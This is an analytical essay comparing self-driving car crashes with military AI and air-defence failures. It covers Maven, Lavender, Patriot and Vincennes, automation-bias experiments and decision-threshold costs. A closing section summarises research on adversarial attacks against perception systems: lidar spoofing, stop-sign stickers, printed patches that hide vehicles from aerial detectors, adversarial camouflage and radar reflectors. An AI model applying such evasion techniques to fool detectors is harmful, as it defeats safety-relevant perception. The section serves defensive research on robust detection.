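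O'Connor reports that the Pentagon had still not published the results of its inquiry on 26 November 2026. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that officials had decided to withhold them until after the elections of 3 November. According to The New York Times (2026), investigators had examined whether AI models or other data-processing programs were to blame. Their findings could change the assessment of Maven's role, so the attribution to over-reliance remains provisional.

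### A stale record compared with a learned mistake

At Minab, a label remained for about ten years after the evidence for it had disappeared. The Tempe crash involved nearly the opposite failure, because Uber's software discarded Elaine Herzberg's earlier positions whenever her label changed. Keeping those positions would have helped in Tempe, but old records are dangerous if nobody checks whether they still apply. A targeting system needs to keep an object's history from second to second and also have a way to retire records over years.

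The Cruise crash in San Francisco is a closer parallel because the taxi's software relied on a digital map that did not match the road, just as planners relied on a stored description of the school. Civilian and military systems can both fail this way even if their perception works perfectly.

At Minab, as in the Kenwood gun alert, somebody had already corrected the mistake, but the correction did not reach the people who acted.

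An autonomous weapon given such a record might abort the attack if it carried a camera and a classifier that could recognise a playground. If it only checked that a building of the expected shape stood at the expected coordinates, it would attack the school with more apparent confirmation of the target than the Tomahawk had. That would be a missing-category failure like those in the Tesla crashes.

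### Lavender and the classification of people

Israel's Lavender system reportedly applied machine learning to records about people. Yuval Abraham (2024) cites six Israeli intelligence officers in *Lavender*, an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972. They said the system scored almost everyone in Gaza on the likelihood of belonging to an armed group and marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. A manual check of a sample had found the system right about 90% of the time.

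The Israeli military denies this description. It said that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one, and that the system in question is a database for cross-referencing intelligence. The dispute is partly about what the software does and partly about whether its output counts as advice or as a decision. A ranked list that is officially only an aid for analysts can still determine most outcomes if they rarely reject it.

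Even if the 90% figure is accurate, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people marked would have been marked wrongly. In a population of about 2.2 million, those errors would affect fewer than one civilian in 500, so the model could classify nearly every civilian correctly and still be wrong about one in ten of the people it marked. The 90% figure also doesn't measure how many militants the software missed.

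The larger difficulty is deciding what counts as an error. Membership of an armed group depends on definitions and is harder for an investigator to establish than the fact that the object in Mill Avenue was a woman with a bicycle. One of Abraham's sources said developers had trained Lavender partly on data about employees of Gaza's internal security ministry, whom the source did not regard as militants. A model trained on those examples may select the wrong people even if it reproduces its labels accurately.

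Road accidents are poor evidence about Lavender because its inputs are reportedly data such as communications and contacts, which have no equivalent of a blocked camera or an unfamiliar view of a truck. Civilian software that scores people for fraud or the risk of reoffending would be a closer comparison. Distribution shift can still occur, for example if displaced civilians change phones and addresses often and so resemble people who do this to avoid surveillance.

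### What investigators would need

The military cases provide evidence that civilian ones cannot. Barisha shows how a correct detection may contribute to a wrongful attack, Minab shows how old records enter a fast targeting process, and the accounts of Lavender suggest how an organisation might use scores assigned to people. None of these cases shows in detail how learned perception fails.

| Case | Where the reported error arose | What outsiders lack |
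|---|---|---|
| Barisha, 2019 | Judging the people in a vehicle that the software had correctly detected | The software's labels and scores, and what the commander saw |
| Somalia, 2017 to 2019 | Unknown | Which strikes used Maven |
| Drones in Ukraine | Unknown | Detections and videos from attacks on the wrong target |
| Minab, 2026 | A database entry that nobody had updated | The Pentagon's findings and Maven's output for the site |
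| Lavender | Scoring people, according to Israeli officers | The scores, the training data and an independent check |

No public record yet shows a learned classifier's output second by second before a military strike. The NTSB published such a sequence for the Tempe crash, so outsiders could separate the classifier's errors from the effects of written rules. An equivalent record for Barisha would contain every label Maven gave the vehicle, with its confidence score, its duration and the time it appeared on someone's screen. It would also have to include the other information the commander had, because the same detection could have been decisive or almost irrelevant. Until armed forces release such a record, civilian accidents will remain the source of the most detailed evidence about how learned perception fails.

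## Human supervisors in cars and in air defence

The best reason to keep citing the Vincennes (1988) and Patriot (2003) accidents is that both involved people working with a machine. People may supervise learned software no better than they supervised software with written rules, in which case those crews are still good evidence about the crews of machine-learning weapons. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* supports this view, arguing that the real risks of military AI come from how people use it and sometimes over-rely on it. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air-defence systems, examines the operator's part in both accidents and in the shootdowns of airliners over Ukraine in 2014 and Iran in 2020.

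### Errors of omission and commission

Kahn and colleagues explain in their 2024 Georgetown study that automation bias can lead to errors of omission, in which a person does nothing because the machine gave no alert, and errors of commission, in which a person follows the machine's wrong advice. Often, people have already become complacent after a long run of successes and stopped making checks they would otherwise make. People can also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice from software, which psychologists call algorithm aversion.

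The accidents that writers group as automation bias involved two kinds of error. The test driver at Tempe and many Tesla drivers made errors of omission, as did the staff who reportedly relied on the Maven Smart System to flag old intelligence before the Minab strike. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado made an error of commission.

Vincennes fits neither description. Aegis did not identify the airliner as civilian, and the crew believed shipmates over the recorded data, which is a different mistake from rejecting a machine's advice. The Georgetown study says that Aegis did identify the airliner as civilian and that the crew failed to take this in, which would make the case an example of bias against automation.

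### Experiments with wrong advice

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues tested how readily people abandon their own judgement when a machine disagrees, in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). In the first of two experiments, 135 people took part in a simulated drone mission. They saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, and each image was marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A humanlike robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. The participants then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

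When the robot disagreed, participants changed their identification 58.3% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%, slightly above the 50% expected by chance. They were still somewhat selective, reversing wrong answers more often than right ones. If they had reversed both equally often, their accuracy would have fallen to about 46%. Those who reversed had also been less confident in their first answer than those who did not.

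The participants could check the robot only against their memory, and nobody told them during the task whether they had been right. Holbrook and colleagues did not intend the task to model real military procedures, so the 58.3% is not an estimate of how often officers would defer to a targeting system.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. An AI or a human analyst then usually offered advice, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer. The main analysis used the easier rounds, in which all the identifying features were at least partly visible.

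Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these rounds, and the public did so in 9.0%. These figures understate the risk because they include rounds in which the AI was right. For rounds in which the AI was wrong, the paper estimates rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and scores in the practice rounds.

The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, and concludes that people were more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. This is doubtful because the analysis covers 516 rounds for the cadets, almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which they received any AI advice. The "rejections" therefore seem to include cadets who had no reason to switch because their first answer already matched the advice.

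Military education may explain why the cadets did better, but the comparison cannot establish this because the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets took it in 2025, when AI tools were much more familiar. Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers, told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

The public sample came from a larger experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Over-reliance was greatest among those who knew a little and levelled off among those who knew most. A short introductory course might therefore make some operators trust a system more than they should.

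The ability to check probably explains much of the gap between the 58.3% in the drone simulation and the lower rates in the aircraft task. But the figures are not directly comparable, because the aircraft task includes rounds in which wrong advice matched a wrong first answer. Neither experiment included hours in which nothing happened. Both tested errors of commission, so they are better evidence about Patriot than about Tempe or Minab.

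### Army and Navy practice

The Georgetown study considers possible causes of automation bias in the user, the machine's design and the organisation, and uses Tesla as its example of a user problem. In 2016, shortly before the first fatal US crash with Autopilot, Tesla's president, Jon McNeill, tested the system. He wrote in an email that he had become so comfortable that he missed exits while absorbed in emails and calls. Drivers mostly learn what such a system can do by using it, and no one tests them when an update changes it.

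On design, the study compares Airbus and Boeing. Airbus software stops pilots from exceeding certain limits, while Boeing's warns them but lets them override it. Both companies have good safety records but have also had disasters. When the autopilot disengaged on Air France 447, an Airbus, the crew stalled the aircraft and did not recover. Two Boeing 737 Max airliners crashed after Boeing added flight-control software without explaining it properly to pilots. The 737 Max crashes are weak evidence of over-trust, since pilots could hardly trust software they knew so little about.

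Comparing Patriot and Aegis is more useful, because the two systems offer similar choices between manual and automatic operation. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, and crews trained with rote drills. The Navy assigned several qualified sailors to identify a track, even when Aegis could do it automatically. A Navy training manual from 1991 warned them that IFF equipment might be faulty.

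An armed force can therefore teach its crews either to defer to a machine or to second-guess it, even when the machines are much alike. The comparison doesn't establish which approach is safer, because it rests on a handful of accidents 15 years apart, in very different circumstances. Even the Navy's manual, written after Vincennes, told sailors who were short of time and had no correct IFF reply to assume that the contact was an enemy, so people who rely on their own judgement can still start from a dangerous assumption.

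### Hawley on trust in Patriot

Long before 2003, Hawley thought the Army's trust in Patriot would lead to trouble. In 1992 he wrote a paper on the human side of automated air defence and urged the people developing the system and its training to be cautious with automatic mode, but without success. After the shootdowns, he gave the paper to the officer who had led the Army's inquiry. A senior technical specialist on the investigating team later told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot".

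According to Hawley, the crews did what the Army had trained them to do, encouraged by their commanders and a widespread belief in Patriot's reliability. "Bias" is therefore a slightly misleading word for their behaviour. Kahn and colleagues point out in the West Point paper that an organisation, not an individual, is at fault when its procedures require staff to trust software more than it deserves.

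Major General Michael Vane, who commanded Fort Bliss, home of the Army's air-defence school, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews vigilant in work he described as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley replied that people are very poor at monitoring a machine that seldom requires intervention, and that it is unreasonable to expect them to do it reliably. He argues that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated, and he is no longer sure what training would be adequate.

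The West Point results are more hopeful but do not contradict Hawley. Training may help people judge a single piece of advice when they are already paying attention. Hawley doubts it can keep them attentive through a long, quiet shift.

He also warns against too little trust. A large missile attack could overwhelm operators who insist on controlling every step. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get permission, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the war, though fortunately there were no more missiles to stop.

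### Blame and the nearest operator

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the public and the press tend to blame the nearest operator, even one who had little control. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. For example, headlines blamed human error for the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, even though the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a crucial tank.

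The response to the Tempe crash began in the same way. Within days, the city's police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and left open the possibility of charges against the test driver. *Machine Failing* describes a naval parallel, the 2017 collision of the USS John McCain with an oil tanker, which killed ten sailors. The Navy first blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software.

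Elish acknowledges that blame does not always fall on the operator. Faulty software caused the Therac-25, a 1980s radiation-therapy machine, to give patients massive overdoses. By the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. At Minab, officials partly blamed over-reliance on AI, which puts some responsibility on staff but also draws attention to the software.

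Elish's argument is about perceptions of responsibility, but it also gives a reason to doubt that human failures are as alike as they look. If people tend to stop looking for causes once they have identified the nearest operator, accidents with quite different causes will all seem to be failures to intervene. This habit may partly explain why a Patriot crew and a Tesla driver seem alike.

### Time to act and information to check

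The supervisors' tasks differed greatly in how much time they allowed and what people could check without relying on the software.

| Supervisor | Usual task | Time to catch the error | Independent information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber test driver, Tempe | Watching a road for hours | A few seconds | The road ahead |
| Vincennes captain | Commanding a ship, then in battle | Less than four minutes | Altitude readouts, other officers, other ships |
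| Patriot crew, Tornado | Watching a screen for rare missiles | About one minute | Almost none |
| Officer approving targets | Reviewing proposed strikes | Varies, and rarely published | Images, records and colleagues, if time allows |

The test driver's routine encouraged complacency. According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, she worked from 4 p.m. to 2:30 a.m. four days a week, and the crash happened about six hours into her shift. She had driven the same 11.2-mile loop 73 times. Uber required her to keep her hands hovering near the wheel and her foot near the brake the whole time. It had also removed the second employee, who used to call out road signs and watch for abnormal driving.

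But she could have checked the car's behaviour by watching the road. Boredom helps explain why she turned to the television show on her phone, although Uber banned drivers from using handheld phones.

The Patriot crew had been watching their screen but had almost nothing else to check it against, so watching more closely would not have helped. Waiting also seemed dangerous to them, since a real missile could have killed them.

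These differences affect the remedies. After Tempe, Uber put two people in each car again, limited each person to four hours at the wheel per shift and two hours without a break, and installed real-time monitoring for distraction. These measures might well have saved Elaine Herzberg, but they would have done little to protect the Tornado. The crew that shot it down needed a better link to headquarters and a wider air picture.

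An officer who approves a list of targets faces a different risk, because approving proposals all day can become a habit. Mikey Dickerson, a former head of the US Digital Service, argues in Military Times that a person whose only job is to approve a machine's actions is "not a safeguard but a design failure". He compares such supervisors with the operators of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine. It stopped so often, with such obscure error messages, that operators got used to pressing a key to continue, dozens or even hundreds of times a day. One operator restarted it several times and unknowingly delivered repeated overdoses.

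Software can also reduce the number of people who might notice a mistake. According to the West Point paper, 20 people using the Maven Smart System matched the performance of a targeting operation that had needed more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. Officers may still examine each strike before approving it. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that Israeli officers had only seconds to assess each target from Lavender were probably wrong. In their view, Israel's use of the system reflected the confidence levels its commanders had chosen to accept. If so, more attentive officers would not have solved the problem, because the commanders had already accepted the risk of error.

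None of these differences depends on whether the software uses machine learning. Patriot remains a better precedent than any car crash for a missile crew with a minute to veto a launch. The Tempe crash is better evidence about someone who watches an autonomous drone for hours and can clearly see what it is doing. Officers approving target lists are more like the Therac-25 operators and the reviewers who passed on the false gun alert at Kenwood than like the supervisors in either of those cases.

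Learned software could still make supervision harder by being more reliable. The West Point paper cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A supervisor whose classifier is right 999 times in 1,000 gets very little practice at catching errors.

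## False alarms, missed objects and suppressed actions

Designers choose the threshold at which the system acts long before a supervisor has to decide anything. Lowering it reduces misses but produces more false alarms. Uber had its system delay braking until the evidence was stronger, while the US Army trained Patriot crews to fire early, and both choices contributed to deaths.

### The rule for acting

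Suppose software estimates the probability p that a hazard is real. Let C_F be the cost of a false alarm and C_M the cost of a miss. If the system acts, it pays C_F when the hazard turns out not to exist, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_F. If it does nothing, it pays C_M when the hazard is real, so the expected cost is p × C_M. Acting is cheaper when

(1 − p) × C_F < p × C_M

Adding p × C_F to both sides gives C_F < p × (C_F + C_M), so the system should act when

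p > C_F ÷ (C_F + C_M)

If a false alarm and a missed hazard are equally bad, the system should act when the probability of a hazard exceeds 50%. If a miss is 99 times worse, the threshold falls to 1%, and the system should act even when there is almost certainly no hazard. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of a bank that may be right to refuse a large card payment even if the payment is probably legitimate.

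Both costs are differences between the results of the wrong decision and the right one, as Ling and Sheng (2008) show in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*. C_M is how much worse it is to ignore a real hazard than to act on it. If braking can only soften a collision, C_M is the harm that braking would prevent. The costs also change with the situation. A needless emergency stop does almost no harm on an empty road, but it is dangerous with a lorry close behind.

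The rule works only if p is accurate. The documentation of scikit-learn, a machine-learning software library, recommends setting the threshold from the consequences of each type of error, provided the model is calibrated and the data are representative and plentiful. A weapon used in unfamiliar terrain may have a poorly calibrated model and data that are scarce and unrepresentative.

### Why most alarms can be false

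Air-defence software might watch 10 hostile tracks and 10,000 harmless ones. If it detects 99% of the hostile tracks and raises a false alarm on 1% of the harmless ones, it produces about 10 true alarms and 100 false ones, so only about 9% of its alarms are correct. By the rule above, firing on every alarm would make sense only if missing a hostile track were more than ten times as bad as shooting at a harmless aircraft.

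Real missiles were even rarer over Iraq in 2003, when Patriot engaged nine while the coalition flew 41,000 sorties. With the same hypothetical error rates and one observation per flight, about 2% of alarms would have been correct.

Designers can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but the detector will then miss more real targets. The invented figures below describe one detector at three settings, each applied to 10 real hazards and 10,000 harmless objects. The last two columns give a weighted total of its errors, counting each false alarm as 1.

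| Threshold | Hazards detected | False-alarm rate | Misses | False alarms | Cost if a miss is 1,000 times worse | Cost if both errors are equally bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99.9% | 5% | 0.01 | 500 | 510 | 500 |
| Medium | 99% | 1% | 0.1 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| High | 90% | 0.1% | 1 | 10 | 1,010 | 11 |

For the same detector, the medium setting is best for someone who thinks a miss is 1,000 times worse than a false alarm, and the high setting is best for someone who thinks the two errors are equally bad. Engineers show all the possible settings as a curve on an ROC plot. *Cost Curves* (2006) explains that this plots the error rate for one class against the accuracy for the other. Changing the threshold only moves the system along its curve, so reducing both errors at once requires a better detector or more information.

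The software can get more information by looking again. Suppose it checks each alarm with a second look that has the same error rates as the first, and that the errors in the two looks are independent. About 9.8 of the true alarms remain, but only one of the 100 false ones does, so 91% of the remaining alarms are correct. The second look takes time, however.

### Uber's one-second hold

When Uber's software detected an emergency, it held back planned hard braking for one second, a feature Uber called action suppression. During that second the software checked the hazard and searched for another path, and the operator could take over. Uber told the NTSB it was worried that false alarms would cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres.

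The worry about needless braking was reasonable. In 25 of the 37 earlier incidents involving Uber's self-driving cars, another vehicle rear-ended the test car, though the NTSB does not say how many of those collisions followed such braking.

Uber's software limited braking to 7 m/s² and jerk, the rate at which braking builds up, to 5 m/s³. If avoiding a collision required exceeding either limit, Uber defined the situation as an emergency and the one-second hold began.

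After the hold, the software checked whether it could avoid the collision within the limits. If so, it braked as hard as the limits allowed. If not, it sounded an alarm and began slowing gently. It would not brake hard to lessen an unavoidable impact.

Under these rules, an emergency was by definition a situation in which braking within the limits could no longer prevent the collision, and waiting another second made preventing it even harder. The vehicle could therefore brake hard only if something else changed, for example if the person moved out of the way. If someone was standing still in the lane, detecting them slightly late could mean that the vehicle barely braked instead of stopping normally.

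The operator was the remaining safeguard but received no alert when the hold began. In Tempe the alarm sounded a second later, 0.2 seconds before impact. An immediate alert would probably not have saved Elaine Herzberg, because the operator needed almost a second to react after looking up at the road. But a false warning does less harm than a false emergency stop, so the rule for acting justifies warning the operator earlier, on weaker evidence. In Volvo's simulation of the crash, the car's standard warning system, which Uber had switched off, alerted the driver 2.5 seconds before impact.

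### How much room the car needed

The distance needed for a full stop can be calculated from Uber's limits, although it is not an NTSB figure. At 45 mph, the highest speed at which Uber tested, a car travels 20.1 metres per second.

1. Braking takes 1.4 seconds to build up to 7 m/s². In that time the car travels 20.1 × 1.4 − (5 × 1.4³ ÷ 6) = 25.9 metres and slows to 15.2 metres per second.
2. At a steady 7 m/s², the car then needs another 15.2² ÷ (2 × 7) = 16.5 metres to stop.

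The total is about 42 metres. Without braking, the car would cover that distance in 2.1 seconds, so braking had to start about 2.1 seconds before impact. The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact.

| Braking from 45 mph | Distance to stop | Latest start before impact |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's limits in Tempe | 42 metres | 2.1 seconds |
| The same braking limit with Uber's later jerk limit of 20 m/s³ | 32 metres | 1.6 seconds |
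| 0.92 g (9 m/s²), reached instantly | 22 metres | 1.1 seconds |

The 0.92 g in the last row is the police estimate of the average braking the car could achieve on that road. Braking force takes time to build up, so the car probably could not have stopped completely in the 1.2 seconds before impact, even without any limits in the software.

However, the car did not need to stop completely to avoid hitting Herzberg, because she was walking and had almost cleared its path. In Volvo's simulation, the standard emergency braking started only 1.4 seconds before impact, yet in most runs the car slowed enough for her to walk past. In the three runs that ended in a collision, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

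Removing the one-second hold alone would have made only a modest difference. Judging by its recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the software detected the emergency. If it had started braking then, and Uber had allowed it to brake even when it could not avoid a collision, it would still have hit her at between 30 and 35 mph under the old jerk limit, compared with the actual 39 mph. Under the later jerk limit, it would have hit her at about 23 mph, with roughly a third of the energy of the actual impact. It would have reached her about a quarter of a second later than it did, still slightly too soon for her to get clear.

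Designing the system not to brake when braking could only soften the impact is hard to defend under the threshold rule, because it amounts to setting C_M at zero once a collision is unavoidable, as if being hit at 39 mph were no worse than being hit at 23. The NTSB concluded that this part of the design increased the risk of testing on public roads. It was less critical of the hold itself, which it thought might be reasonable from a technical point of view because a system under development makes mistakes.

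It objected that such a system needs other safeguards, and Uber had disabled one by switching off Volvo's emergency braking. Uber and Volvo had technical reasons for this, since their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Their engineers solved both problems after the crash.

### What happened without the hold

Uber shortened the hold in steps and then removed it. It also raised the jerk limit and let the car brake hard to lessen an impact. When the NTSB asked about side effects, Uber said that false alarms, meaning hard braking for emergencies that did not exist, had not increased at test speeds of up to 25 mph.

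This is encouraging, but it is the company's own statement, and the tests took place in easy conditions on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. At 25 mph, a car can stop in about 11 metres under the new limits, so it can wait to brake until a hazard is close and its sensors have a clear view. At 45 mph, it would have to decide whether to brake from 32 metres away. Uber had also changed other parts of the software, including how it tracked objects, and better perception may have let Uber remove the hold without causing more false alarms. So the result doesn't show that the hold was unnecessary in March 2018.

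Hackaday, a technology website, argued soon after the crash that Uber and Tesla had both dealt with false alarms by making the software less likely to brake and leaving a person to catch what it missed. The Army had divided the work similarly with Patriot. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) says that operators were expected to "take care of" whatever the system could not handle. The designers had paid little attention to what those tasks were or whether people could do them.

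### The fear of a missed missile

In air defence, the fear of missing a missile lowers the threshold. The US Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets*, a review of the 1991 Gulf War, counts at least 60 false warnings of Iraqi missile attacks. Most of them probably came from satellites that detected heat, which can come from an exploding bomb as well as a missile launch. Commanders preferred to warn people quickly and cancel the alarm later. A low threshold was sensible for warnings because a missed attack could kill people, while a false warning sent them to shelters in hot chemical suits, for two hours at one field hospital.

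Patriot also had false alarms, some of which led to launches. The review found that batteries had fired 22 or 24 missiles at 20 false targets. Stray signals from American equipment, including aircraft jamming pods and airport radars, had entered the exposed back of the Patriot radar, and the software treated them as missiles. Computers were making the firing decisions at that stage. Units later switched to manual firing, and engineers changed the software and put makeshift shrouds on the radars. The review found no launches at false targets after 23 January.

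The harm a false alarm does depends on who else is in the air. A missile fired into an empty sky mainly wastes ammunition, but in 2003 a false missile track led to the death of an F/A-18 pilot. A threshold that was tolerable in one place may therefore be much too risky in another.

Some of the false alarms in 1991 were also mistaken for successes. On 18 January, Patriots fired over Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, although Iraq had launched nothing at the city, and a battery received credit for the first successful interception of a Scud. The review found only one record from the time in which the reported attack was correctly identified as an error. If an army counts its false alarms as hits, its records will seem to justify a low threshold. Hawley attributes the Army's later unquestioning trust in Patriot partly to the system's apparent success against Scuds.

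The threshold was also wrong for 2003, when friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered missiles. Elkan gives a formula for correcting a probability when the share of objects that really are targets (the base rate) changes. The formula is simplest to apply using odds.

Suppose designers expect equal numbers of missiles and friendly aircraft, and a track that meets their criteria for a missile is 99% likely to be one, which is odds of 99 to 1. If there are instead 4,000 friendly aircraft for every missile, roughly the Defense Science Board's ratio for Iraq, the same software and radar data give odds of 99 to 4,000. The track then has only about a 2.4% chance of being a missile, so the label alone is almost useless for identifying one.

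The crew that shot down the Tornado applied the threshold it had been given. The American Forces Press Service reported that US Central Command found the crew had followed existing procedures and rules and had not been negligent. According to the Ministry of Defence, waiting would probably have saved the aircraft. In Tempe, by contrast, Uber's software waited for a second during which the car could have been braking.

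American forces are still making such mistakes under threat of attack. On 4 December 2026, a US fighter shot down an American F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz while Iranian drones and missiles were threatening the area (The New Voice of Ukraine, *CENTCOM confirms American F-16 that crashed near Strait of Hormuz was downed*, 2026). The pilot ejected. *Air Force F-16 downed by US aircraft* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the military attributed the loss to "incorrect targeting". The investigation is continuing, so it is too early to say whether software or the fear of missing a drone contributed.

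### Written rules and learned scores

Rule-based and learned systems both face this trade-off, so it does not favour either the driving accidents or the air-defence accidents as evidence. Patriot's engineers had no single probability to adjust, but they could broaden or narrow the criteria for classifying an object as a hostile missile. When the British inquiry called for tighter criteria, it was in effect asking for a higher threshold. Developers of a learned classifier can make the same kind of adjustment by changing the score at which the system acts.

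Many real systems combine learned components with hand-written rules. Uber's perception was mostly learned, but the hold, the braking limits and the policy of not trying to soften an impact were written rules. A future weapon could likewise use a neural network to identify a vehicle and a hand-written rule to set how high the network's confidence score must be before the weapon fires. A badly chosen rule would be dangerous even if the network worked well.

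A learned score makes the threshold easier to change, but this can give designers false confidence. Developers commonly change the mix of training examples when one class is rare, as Elkan describes. A model trained on equal numbers of tanks and trucks may give tank scores that are far too high in an area with one tank for every 1,000 trucks. Developers can correct the scores if they know the true proportions, but in a war they may not. The engineers who wrote Patriot's criteria had no better way of knowing how many friendly jets would be in the sky.

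### When the software is unsure

Cars and weapons differ in their safe default, which is what the system should do when the evidence is unclear. NHTSA asks developers of driverless cars to plan for a "minimal risk condition", a state the car can fall back on when something goes wrong. Arizona's rules give coming to a complete stop as an example. A weapon searching for targets, by contrast, should hold fire.

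| System | Safe default | Effect of waiting for more evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless car approaching a possible hazard | Brake | Less room to stop |
| Weapon searching for targets | Hold fire | The target may escape |
| Air defence facing a possible missile | None | Less time to intercept |

A false alarm is more dangerous in a weapon than in a car because firing is the most dangerous thing a weapon can do, whereas braking is the safe option for a car, despite the risk of being hit from behind. A one-second delay before acting, like Uber's, could therefore be a useful safeguard in a drone that hunts vehicles. Making such a drone act sooner on doubtful detections, a lesson someone might draw from the Tempe crash, would make it more dangerous.

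In self-defence, holding fire is also dangerous, because a real missile could kill the crew. Designers can use the available time to warn people early, and can delay the launch until the last moment at which it could work. But the crew or the software must then choose between firing and holding fire, and either may kill someone. Driverless cars rarely face such a choice, because they can usually slow down when a detection is uncertain.

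The crews in the Vincennes and Patriot accidents believed they were under attack and had minutes or less to respond. That is a good reason to prefer these accidents as precedents for defensive weapons, and to be cautious about applying them to offensive ones. A drone searching for trucks is seldom in that position, and if it lets a truck go, it or another drone may find the truck again the next day. The air-defence cases therefore exaggerate the pressure to fire that such a drone would normally be under.

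Cars are a closer match for one part of an offensive weapon, the software that checks for civilians near a target. In both, the deadly error is to miss a person, and the safe response to a doubtful detection is for the car to brake or the weapon to abort its attack. Such a weapon needs a high threshold for deciding that a vehicle is a tank and a low one for deciding that someone may be standing beside it.

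## Deliberate deception on the battlefield and ordinary data on the road

Armies hide their vehicles, build fake ones and adapt to the sensors that search for them, whereas pedestrians do not try to make a driverless car misclassify them. Crash records therefore leave out deliberate deception, which may be the main cause of error in a machine-learning weapon. This is a serious objection to using those records as evidence about autonomous weapons.

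Perception systems also make mistakes when nobody is trying to fool them, so an analysis needs to distinguish deception from other things that make a scene unfamiliar.

| Source of error | On the road | In war | After developers fix it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare natural input | A tow truck pulling a pickup at an angle | A tank lying on its side | The fix usually lasts |
| Distribution shift | Taxis moving from city streets to freeways | Smoke, battle damage, new equipment | The fix lasts until conditions change again |
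| Adversarial input, arranged on purpose to cause an error | Stickers on a stop sign | Decoys, or paint chosen to confuse a detector | The enemy looks for another trick |

A detector's average error rate is a poor guide to how it will perform against an enemy, who can choose the inputs it handles worst. Suppose a detector misses trucks in one paint scheme out of 1,000. If drivers chose their paint at random, it would miss 0.1% of trucks. An enemy with a copy of the detector could search for that scheme on a computer and paint every truck in it, and the detector would then miss nearly all of them. Without a copy, the enemy would have to guess the scheme or find it by seeing which trucks survive.

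### Experiments with patches and camouflage

Civilian research includes evidence about deception, though crash records do not. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2026) reviews early attacks on driving systems. In 2015 researchers used cheap laser equipment to add false objects to a lidar's view. In 2018 another group made small additions to a stop sign that caused a model to classify it as a speed limit sign. In 2019 another group developed more advanced lidar attacks.

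Later experiments attacked software that finds cars from above, which is closer to a drone's task. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, used full knowledge of a detector to design printed patterns that would lower its score for the presence of an object. In digital tests, strips around the car worked best, cutting the score by about 86%. Outdoors, a printed sheet on the roof worked better, cutting the score by 66% to 80%, so the digital tests were a poor guide to which pattern would work on a real car.

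Developers can also train detectors to resist such patterns. In *ARMOR* (2026), a patch on a real car's roof cut an undefended detector's confidence to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, while a detector trained this way kept a confidence of 0.75. In tests with moving, palm-sized model vehicles, the figures were 0.11 and 0.59.

Much of the work on military targets has been tested only in simulation. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) describes patterns that look like ordinary splinter camouflage. On computer-generated people, a detector's average precision was 0.26 with an optimised pattern and 0.70 with a random pattern in the same colours. Changing the colours removed most of the effect, so mud or faded dye might do the same to a real uniform. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, simulated metal reflectors near a tank in an imaging radar's view. With four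 reflectors and full knowledge of the model, the attack succeeded 69.1% of the time. They note that nobody has yet demonstrated such an attack physically from start to finish.

The best test with real military vehicles used branches, nets and other military camouflage rather than special patterns. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a detector at the Dutch defence research organisation TNO on photographs of 15 types of vehicle without camouflage, then tested it on 303 photographs of camouflaged vehicles. Its score fell from 86.6 to 56.8 out of 100, on a measure that combines finding a vehicle, naming its type and locating it precisely.

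Most of the photographs were close-ups in which the vehicle was still clearly visible, so the main difficulty was telling similar types apart. A weapon that confused two of the tanks in the test, the Russian T-90 and the American M1A2, could attack its own side.

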